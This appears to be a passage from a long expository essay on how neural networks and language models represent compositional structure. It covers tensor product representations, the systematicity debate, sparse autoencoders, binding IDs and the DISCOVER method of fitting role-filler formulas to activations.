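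Unbinding multiplies the sentence's code by a vector for the role, and a network that merely adds the two runs into trouble. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a unit should be active whenever the answer to a question is "cats", and that its input is a weighted sum of the sentence's code and a code for the question. For "cats chase dogs", the question "who chases?" must activate the unit and "who gets chased?" must not, so "who chases?" has to contribute more to the sum. For "dogs chase cats" it has to contribute less, and it can't do both. The network can get around this with separate hidden units for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but each of them needs training examples of its own, so what the network learns about cats in one position doesn't carry over to the other. The proof doesn't cover networks that multiply their inputs together.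 (Transformers do this in attention.)

### Costs, trees and a remaining ambiguity

TPRs need a lot of units. Binding a filler of n numbers to a role of m numbers gives a matrix of nm numbers, and unbinding k roles exactly requires role vectors of at least k numbers. With word vectors of 1,000 numbers and fifty roles, a sentence takes up 50,000 units.

One can use more roles than dimensions and accept some error. Smolensky calculated that if the role vectors are random, with N numbers each and length one, the average intrusion of one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). For N = 1,000, this is about 2.5%, so about forty bindings would fit before the intrusions, added up ignoring their signs, were as large as the correct filler. In practice many of the errors would cancel. Smolensky calls this gradual loss of accuracy graceful saturation, in contrast to a set of slots, which stores everything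 perfectly until it is full and then has to leave things out.

Trees only require more roles. "Cats chase dogs" has the subject on its left branch and the phrase "chase dogs" on its right branch, so "chase" is at the left of the right branch and "dogs" at the right of the right branch. If each position in the tree has its own independent role vector, a single matrix can pull out the whole phrase. It sends the vector for "left of the right branch" to the one for "left", sends "right of the right branch" to "right", and sends everything on the left branch to zero. What remains is

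chase ⊗ left + dogs ⊗ right,

which is exactly the code that "chase dogs" would have on its own. The same matrix works whatever the words are. Smolensky shows that linear maps can also go the other way and join the codes of two trees into the code of a larger one. Larger constituents are therefore just as reusable as words. But the number of positions doubles with each level of branching, so the lowest level of a tree ten levels deep has 1,024 positions, and with word vectors of 500 numbers these alone would need 512,000 units.

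TPRs solve the binding problem for one sentence at a time. If a network adds the codes of two sentences, "cats chase dogs" plus "dogs chase cats" gives (2, 0; 2, 0), and so does "cats chase cats" plus "dogs chase dogs". This is the ambiguity that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in sets of features like John-as-agent. Smolensky's remedy is to choose roles that depend on context, such as "chaser of dogs" instead of "subject". But these roles can also be ambiguous. For instance, if a letter's role is defined by its immediate neighbours, the strings aaa and aaaa contain the same set of bindings. Another remedy is to bind each sentence to a further role, such as "first clause", which makes the code larger.

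### Circular convolution and other compressed codes

Several later schemes keep the code the same size as the vectors that go into it. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, bind a filler to a role by circular convolution. Numbering the entries of each vector from 0 to n − 1, entry k of the result is

(f ⊛ r)ₖ = the sum of all products fᵢrⱼ for which i + j = k,

where the counting goes round in a circle, so that n counts as 0, n + 1 as 1, and so on. For vectors of two numbers, the result is (f₀r₀ + f₁r₁, f₀r₁ + f₁r₀). All four products also appear in the tensor product, so circular convolution amounts to adding up the entries of f ⊗ r along its diagonals.

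In the example with cats = (1, 0), this turns the matrix for "cats chase dogs" into (0, 2) and the matrix for "dogs chase cats" into (2, 0). The two sentences still have different codes, with half as many numbers. But "dogs chase dogs" also becomes (0, 2), so the compressed code no longer records the subject. Such collisions are very unlikely with random vectors of several hundred numbers. Unbinding then returns a noisy copy of the filler, which the system has to compare with the vector of every word in its vocabulary to find the closest match.

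McCoy and colleagues count holographic reduced representations and the other major vector symbolic architectures, as such schemes are known, as special cases of a slightly more general formula,

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b,

which they call a linearly transformed TPR. Here W is a matrix that acts on the entries of the tensor product written out as one long list, and b is a constant vector. For circular convolution, W adds up the diagonals and b is zero. Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme binds two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries, and in that case W keeps the main diagonal and discards the rest. Any scheme fits if each number in its bindings is a weighted sum of products of a filler number and a role number. W can also stretch and rotate the space, so the formula covers codes that look nothing like a tidy grid of products.

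That flexibility helps researchers who fit the formula to trained networks, because nobody expects a network to use Smolensky's layout exactly. But they can't tell from a good fit which scheme the network uses. The general formula also doesn't guarantee exact unbinding, since W may discard information, as it did with the subject of "dogs chase dogs".

### Are superimposed parts really parts?

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the symbols for the parts occur inside the symbol for the whole, as the word "cats" occurs in the sentence "cats chase dogs". Functional compositionality only requires general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. TPRs with independent roles are functionally compositional but usually not concatenative. For example, the code (4,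 2; 4, −2) does not contain (3, 1), the vector for cats. Since van Gelder thought that Classicists were committed to concatenation, he concluded that connectionists could have compositional representations and still reject the language of thought.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered that Smolensky still faced the old dilemma of either failing to explain systematicity or implementing a Classical system. They kept to the strict sense of "constituent", in which a part must be present whenever the whole is. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, thinks their real worry was that the vector for "cats" is absent when a network holds the code for "cats chase dogs", and so can't affect what happens next. Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to say that a TPR has constituents "in an extended sense", but they accused Smolensky of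 confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure.

They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The matrix (1, 1; 1, −1) is the sum of cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object, but it is also the sum of (5, 0; 0, 0) and (−4, 1; 1, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs, so something must explain why cats ⊗ subject is a part of it and (5, 0; 0, 0) is not. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that a Classical string does not determine its own parts either. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a machine from cutting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical machine finds the words because its wiring treats spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network can likewise have wiring that unbinds roles.

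Phillips argues more generally that whether a part is explicit in a code depends on the process that takes the code apart. JOHNELSON could be split into JOHN and ELSON or JOH and NELSON, and 12 could come from 3 × 4, from 11 + 1 or from the digits 1 and 2. This answers the objection about uniqueness, but it also means that one can't tell what a code's parts are without looking at the network that reads it.

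The claim that superimposed parts can't cause anything is too strong. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) describes a drinks machine, adapted from an example by Martin Davies, that accepts four kinds of token. Round tokens produce coffee and square ones tea, while red tokens add milk and blue ones don't. A round red token's redness and roundness are in the same place and can't be physically separated, yet each has its own effect. Lormand also considers a mind that works by sound, in which an oboe stands for John, a trumpet for Mary and a drum for loving, and the oboe plays middle C when John is the one who loves. The sounds overlap in the air, but a suitable receiver could still respond to the oboe.

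Lormand accepts that such a mind could be systematic without a language of thought, because its symbols wouldn't be literal pieces of one another. But he doubts that connectionist networks can work this way. Each unit's activity is in a different place, he argues, so patterns of activity combine like particles, not waves. This doesn't seem right for TPRs with distributed vectors, in which the bindings for "cats" and "dogs" cover the same units at the same moment and add up as sound waves do.

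Whether these codes amount to a language of thought depends largely on how the term is defined. Aydede thinks they do if they work as claimed, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, combinatorial structure and processes sensitive to it, don't require concatenation. Guarini disagrees because the physical processes that take a TPR apart don't correspond step by step to those that take a sentence apart. Both could accept the same description of a network. For someone studying a trained model, it matters more whether changing the "cats" component would change the output as the description implies.

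### Smolensky's replies

Smolensky agreed that networks can contain useful symbolic structure but denied that they must process it one symbol at a time. His 1990 paper treats taking the right branch of a tree as a mathematical relation between two activity patterns, which the network need not carry out as a step in a computation. The processing consists of many units influencing one another in parallel. McCoy and colleagues call this view limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them.

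Smolensky also proposed a looser kind of constituent. Subtracting a network's features for an empty cup from its features for a cup with coffee leaves features such as a burnt odour and a hot liquid touching porcelain. On his account, these represent coffee in a cup. A similar subtraction for a can of coffee leaves burnt-smelling granules, so the network has no single pattern for coffee, only a family of related ones. Lormand objects that the first set of features simply represents a hot brown liquid touching porcelain, whatever the context. The network would need something else to treat the liquid and the granules as the same stuff, and that might well be an ordinary symbol for coffee. Tensor product representations (TPRs) avoid this problem because the vector for a filler stays the same in every role, although its effect on individual units varies.

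*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (Fodor, 1997) rejects a later version of Smolensky's view, on which the vectors encode Classical trees and these trees explain compositionality without acting as causes. It is hard to see how a tree could explain what a network does if nothing in the network depended on it. But the encoded tree can be used to predict how altering part of the code would change the output. If these predictions were correct, the parts would be causes in the ordinary sense that changing them changes the output, even though the underlying process consists of units affecting other units.

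### Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences

Lormand argued that a network would have to unpack a compressed code before reasoning with it. He compared such codes to abbreviations that little men in the head write on blackboards to save space. To apply a general rule, such as "if you want some X and there is some in container Y, find Y", the men must first write the abbreviation out in full. The network could instead connect abbreviations directly to one another, but Lormand thought it would then need a separate connection for every case, which would reduce its reasoning to mere association.

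The philosopher David Chalmers tested a third possibility, that a network could learn a general rule that works directly on compressed codes. He first published the experiment in 1990 and summarises it in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passives such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passives.

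Chalmers first trained a recursive auto-associative memory, a kind of network invented by Jordan Pollack, to compress the sentences. It has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, and it learns to reproduce its input at the output. The input is divided into three blocks of 13 units, each of which can hold a word, so the hidden layer compresses three 13-number vectors into one. That vector can then be used as one of the three inputs in a later step, so the network can encode a tree from the bottom up. After training, it decoded all 250 sentences correctly.

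Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to convert the compressed code of an active sentence into the code of its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. Networks trained to convert passive to active also scored 100%.

This is good evidence against Lormand's claim that direct connections between codes can produce only association, because a network that had memorised 75 separate pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest. It also supports functional compositionality in general, but not TPRs in particular, since Pollack's network compresses its inputs with a learned nonlinear function.

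The test was easy in some respects. The compressing network was trained on all the sentences, including those that Chalmers held back from the conversion network, so the experiment doesn't show that it could encode new ones. And the conversion network's 75 training pairs almost certainly included all five possible words for each position. The philosopher Robert Hadley calls success under these conditions weak systematicity. Strong systematicity would require handling a word in a position where it had never occurred in training. Chalmers says the experiment isn't a model of human learning, because people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

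Chalmers concludes that the network performed the conversion without extracting the words. The design reserves no place for them, and 13 hidden units are too few to hold three of the original 13-unit word codes side by side. But the success rates alone don't rule out the possibility that the hidden layer represented the subject, verb and object in separate directions, which would be a compressed form of extraction.

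### Possible or necessary?

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated a network that is sensitive to parts without making them explicit, but thought such a network would still not explain why minds must be systematic. They argued that one could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but one could equally wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents something unrelated, such as zSq.

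Guarini replies that this is only true of connectionist networks in general. A network that has vectors for a, R and b, vectors for the roles, and the operations of binding and addition can't help being able to build both aRb and bRa. TPRs also tie these sentences together mathematically. The code for "dogs chase cats" equals the code for "cats chase cats" plus the code for "dogs chase dogs" minus the code for "cats chase dogs". A linear process therefore has no freedom in how it responds to "dogs chase cats" once its responses to the other three are fixed. With an unstructured list of four codes, it could respond to each in any way at all. (Smolensky discusses the same relation as a limitation, because it prevents a simple memory from storing arbitrary responses to all four.)

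Chalmers adds that a human brain wired differently might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. He suggests that a full explanation would identify a property that makes a network systematic and show that networks acquire it under any reasonable conditions of development. TPRs are a candidate for this property. Chalmers admitted that connectionists could not yet explain how it develops. Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that connectionists lacked a full explanation, although Aizawa's argument suggests that Classicists lacked one too.

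### Testing for causes

Testing whether a network uses these parts takes an experiment, and the mathematics of TPRs can be used to design one. Adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to a sentence's code changes its subject from cats to dogs. In the running example, the added term is the matrix (−1, −1; 1, 1). Adding it to the code for "cats chase dogs" gives (0, 0; 2, 0), which is the code for "dogs chase dogs". If the network uses these parts, it should now answer "dogs" when asked who does the chasing, and its answer about who gets chased should not change.

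A single success would be weak evidence, because almost any large change to an activation will have some effect. The same edit should work across many verbs and objects, including combinations not used to estimate the vectors. It should also work better than edits of the same size based on a different decomposition, such as the one that made (5, 0; 0, 0) a part. If the effects of those edits were just as predictable, the objection about uniqueness would stand. McCoy and colleagues have made edits of this kind in language models, for example by moving an adjective from the subject of a sentence to its object.

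Such edits wouldn't show whether a network has to unpack its codes before using them. Testing that would require examining the steps between the code and the output. Lormand's view suggests that some part of the hidden layer in Chalmers's conversion network carries the subject separately from the verb and object, and that changing only this part would change the corresponding name in the passive. If no such part existed and the network still handled new sentences correctly, that would support Chalmers's claim that it converts sentences without taking them apart.

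## Features in language models and how they are linked to one another

Most researchers who look for parts in a language model start from something simpler than fillers and roles, namely feature directions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes features as directions or linear subspaces, and an activation is their sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

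x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where x is the activation, vᵢ is a vector of length one for feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature. At the word "cats", the strengths of "animal" and "plural" might be high, while thousands of others, such as the strength of "legal text", would be zero.

If the vectors are all at right angles, the dot product of x with vᵢ is exactly aᵢ. But an n-dimensional space has room for only n such vectors, and a model probably needs many more features than that. In superposition, m is larger than n and the vectors are only roughly at right angles.

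Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their vectors are 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, x is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values correctly leaves only the first feature. When the first two are active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and x is zero, just as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Features interfere less in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, because most pairs of directions there are nearly perpendicular.

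### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for feature directions without being told what to look for. It takes in an activation, converts it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the two steps are

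f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, computes f. Its function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength, adds up the results, and adds the constant b_dec. Apart from that constant, the output is the sum in the linear representation hypothesis.

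Training adjusts the weights to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

as small as possible on average over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, commonly the sum of the entries of f, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. (Some SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.)

In the miniature example, an encoder could use v₁, v₂ and v₃ as its rows, with no constants. For x = (1, 0) it computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into f = (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 1 times v₁, which equals x. Researchers name each latent of a real SAE by reading passages that activate it.

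### Latents that split, absorb and combine

Constituents should form a stock of parts that the network reuses. But the researcher chooses how many latents an SAE has, and different numbers give different latents. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it could be harmless, since "animal" and "cat" can both be real categories.

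Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "animal" and another for "cat". Every cat is an animal, so training can build the animal direction into the cat latent and leave the animal latent off for text about cats. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. The "animal" latent then responds to dogs and horses but not cats, so its label is wrong. David Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 in latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but missed certain words.

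Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Other latents repeated information that the smaller SAE already represented, so they made its reconstructions worse unless Leask and colleagues removed similar latents from it.

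Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because a blue square then activates only one.

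The same would happen with Evans's toy language of ten names and ten predicates. Twenty latents could represent its hundred sentences with two active at a time, but a hundred latents could do it with one. A large enough SAE would tend to learn one latent per sentence, even if the network had separate parts for "Anna" and "sings". Goodale and Mascarenhas count a grammar as simple when its rules are short, whereas an SAE's penalty depends on how many latents each input activates. A latent for a whole combination is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the parts.

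To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces of a latent, a language model picked the original latent's description out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

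This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE doesn't identify the atomic units. It accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which presumably has the same problems. It also isn't obvious that the pieces are constituents, since "scientist" and "German" describe Einstein, much as "unmarried man" defines "bachelor". Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

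### The days of the week

Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can separate it into either statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while different dog breeds are never active together. A circle is irreducible. If day d of the week has the coordinates (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)), knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the circle is rotated.

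To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. They then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Next, they moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle contains most of the information about the starting day that the models use. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

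In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in the same way as it adds ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the number they predicted, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), and it never gave a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers later. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting month on its circle also changes the number that goes into the sum.

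The model also does not seem to use the space between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the model's expected departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily round the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

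The weekdays therefore behave more like seven separate symbols that happen to lie in a circle. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete to begin with and that colours might behave differently.

Curved features may also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often find different latents. For example, seven latents can cover a circle, each responding to one stretch of it. Seven others, rotated slightly, can also cover it, as can twelve narrower ones. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that such sets are equally valid descriptions of the same shape. In their experiments, SAEs usually used some latents for small regions of a shape and others for the whole shape. If they are right, the shape or the subspace that contains it stays the same across SAEs even when the latents differ, and researchers have to study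 groups of latents together. Studying groups wouldn't help with combinations like "blue square", where the SAE merges two features that vary independently.

### What a set of features leaves out

Even a perfect list of the features in the activation for "Ann has the cup, Bill has the key" would not show who has what. A plain sum of word vectors has the same limitation. The list omits how the network combines the features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call relational composition.

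A network could preserve the relation by transforming one of the vectors before adding it. At the token "cup", for instance, it could store

cup + A·Ann,

where A is a fixed matrix that turns a vector for a person into a vector for "the person who has this". Attention can do something similar when it adds an earlier token's value to the current activation.

If A greatly changes the direction of vectors, then Ann and A·Ann are almost at right angles, and an SAE will give them separate latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the second an echo feature. With m features and one such matrix, the SAE finds up to 2m directions. A feature and its echo come from the same vector, unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object", but the SAE's output does not show which directions belong together.

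Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Suppose a probe detects toxic language at the last token of a prompt, but its direction is an echo of an earlier toxic word. Subtracting that direction removes the record of the earlier word and may have little effect on how toxic the next word is.

If a network instead multiplied features together, as in a compressed TPR, m features could give m² directions. With 10,000 features, that would be 100 million directions, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine an SAE that learns "inspiring" and "architecture" but not their combination, because its training data has too few examples of inspiring architecture. They describe all these arguments as conjectural.

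More recent experiments partly support them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. They trained a probe made of several linear classifiers and a component that learned which classifier to use for which character. One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the character before. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "this person is brave" and "the previous person was brave" have different directions, much like a feature and its echo. But traits with similar directions in one set often did not have similar directions in the other. A single rotation would have preserved these similarities, so the relation between the two sets must be more complicated than in the idealised case.

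*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a much simpler setting, a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could read the board from its activations with 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector per square, one per state and a matrix that links them to the activations. This probe was also 99% accurate, and the researchers could recover the separate directions from it. Editing the board through the probe changed the model's legal moves as predicted, with almost no errors.

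The probe needed only 58% as many parameters, but this figure overstates how much structure the squares share. Choosing among three states takes only two independent directions per square, or 128 in all, and the probe used 104, so the squares share only a modest amount of structure.

### Binding identifiers

When a transformer processes "Ann has the cup, Bill has the key", the words "Ann", "cup", "Bill" and "key" each have their own activation, and the model has to link each name to the right object. To answer "What does Bill have?" later, attention must select the activation at "key" rather than the one at "cup".

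*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models attach abstract tags, called binding IDs, to their activations. If a prompt pairs Ann with a cup and Bill with a key, "Ann" and "cup" get one ID, and "Bill" and "key" get another. To answer a question about which object goes with Bill, the model looks up the ID at "Bill" and retrieves the object with the same ID.

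One experiment tested whether the model simply takes the object in second place as Bill's. If it did, swapping the activations at "cup" and "key" should have made it answer that Bill has the cup. The model still answered that he has the key, because each activation's ID moved with it.

A binding ID serves the same purpose as the extra role "first clause" in a TPR, which keeps the codes of two sentences distinct when a network adds them. It isn't a constituent in the usual sense, because it has no meaning outside its text and matters only for whether it matches another ID. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore suspect that SAEs and probes will often miss binding IDs. The ID that links Ann to her cup in one text could link a city to its mayor in another, so a latent for it would have no consistent topic.

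### Three ways to find the key

Later researchers concluded that the tags follow the order of the text, and that the model retrieves an object by working out which clause the question is about. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that this works well for two or three clauses but badly for twenty. They distinguish three mechanisms for answering "What does Bill have?":

- The positional mechanism notes that Bill is in the second clause and returns the object of the second clause.
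- The lexical mechanism looks for the object that is bound to the name "Bill".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the key itself, which the model has found in an earlier step.

A model might need the reflexive mechanism to answer a question such as "Who has the key?" The activation at "Bill" contains nothing about the key, because the key comes later in the text, so searching the names for "the one with the key" would fail. But the activation at "key" can contain information about Bill, so the model can use it to get a pointer to "Bill" and then follow the pointer.

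All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts that pull them apart. Adapted to the present example, the first text is "Ann has the cup, Bill has the key, Carl has the pen, Dora has the hat. What does Dora have?" The second is "Bill has the cup, Ann has the pen, Carl has the key, Dora has the hat. What does Ann have?" They ran the model on both and copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet retrieved it. The model then completes the first text, and its answer depends on what the copied activation contained:

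| Mechanism | What the activation carries over | Answer in the first text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| positional | "second clause" | key |
| lexical | "Ann" | cup |
| reflexive | pointer to "pen" | pen |
| none of them | nothing relevant | hat |

In this design, "pen" is also the correct answer to the second question, so the activation might contain the answer rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the second text's answer does not occur in the first. The model did not give that answer, as one would expect if the activation contained a pointer, because the first text had nothing for it to point to. In the same experiment one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give that answer.

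They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of twenty clauses. In the first and last clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone. In the middle clauses, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from nearby clauses, as if position were encoded only roughly. The other two mechanisms compensated, with the lexical one dominating when the answer came last in its clause and the reflexive one when it came first.

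Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula. If p, l and r are the clauses picked out by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, the score of clause i is

w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex (if i = l) + w_ref (if i = r).

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p and is greatest in the middle of the list. They estimated the weights from interventions on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the nine models, and compared the formula's probabilities with the model's own on held-out data. The similarity averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The positional mechanism alone, without the blur, scored 0.44, worse than treating every clause as equally likely (0.50), because in the middle of the list it often gives a high probability to the wrong clause. The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over many texts, so it isn't the share of individual answers that the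 formula predicts correctly.

The mix of mechanisms also depends on the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest that this is why language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

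### Several facts about each person

These experiments use one relation at a time. If Ann has the cup but wants the pen, knowing that an object belongs with Ann isn't enough to tell whether she has it or wants it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts with several relations, such as where each person was born and where they live now. From the activation at each city's name in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they could read off the order in which the text introduces the person and the order in which it introduces the relation. Plotted along the two main directions, these activations form a grid with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

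The models also use the grid. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activation across it, the model's preference for that city as an answer was highest in the correct cell and fell off smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. In the example, "key" might occupy the cell for second person and first relation. The grid is closer to a system of roles than a single ID is, because each person coordinate is reused across relations.

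Models have more trouble linking features when two facts share a token. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The words "food" and "drinks" each follow both names and both verbs, so an unordered set of features would be the same for both. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance at identifying who prepares what, and several much larger models often failed. Most of them were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

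A token can also carry information about a second person. In the lists of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey could decode the previous person's trait from the next person's tokens, and Qwen3-32B used this record to answer who came after Alice. But when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, replacing the record had almost no effect, while replacing the activations on the tall person's own tokens did change the answer. Whether a model uses a part therefore depends on the task.

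The newest models Bogdan and Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly got the sentences about food and drinks right. The researchers saw only these models' answers, not their activations, so it is unclear whether the models bind two facts at one token or avoid the problem by spreading the facts over several tokens.

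## Replacing activations with explicit role-filler formulas

If an activation is a sum of fillers bound to roles, then a list of those fillers and roles should be enough to compute it. McCoy and colleagues test this with a method called DISCOVER. They fit a formula that turns such a list into a vector, replace the network's activation with that vector, and check whether the network still produces the right output. This is a harder test than probing because the formula has to supply everything the rest of the network needs for its task, while a probe only has to find one property in an activation.

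### How DISCOVER works

Their introductory example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a single vector as it goes. The first half of this network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The second half, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must record which letters were in the list and where. DISCOVER then takes four steps:

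1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme. The fillers here are the letters. If the roles are positions counted from the left, Q M Z becomes Q in first place, M in second and Z in third.
2. Run the encoder on many lists and record the vector it computes for each.
3. Fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b, the linearly transformed TPR described earlier. This means adjusting the vector for every letter, the vector for every role, W and b until the formula's outputs are as close as possible to the recorded vectors. The network itself doesn't change.
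4. Give the decoder the formula's output for new lists, and count how often it writes the whole answer correctly.

McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes. They differ in what they record about a letter, such as the M in Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C |
| --- | --- |
| left-to-right | second |
| right-to-left | third from the end |
| bidirectional | second, and third from the end |
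| Wickelroles | between Q and Z |
| bag-of-words | present |

They trained ten copies of the reversing network. With bidirectional roles, the decoder was at least 99.98% accurate on the formula's vectors for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. The bag-of-words scheme, which gives every letter the same role and so discards the order, also did badly.

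The formula can fail because it requires the codes of different lists to satisfy certain equations. With left-to-right roles, for example, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. A network that computes a complicated nonlinear function of its input need not satisfy these equations.

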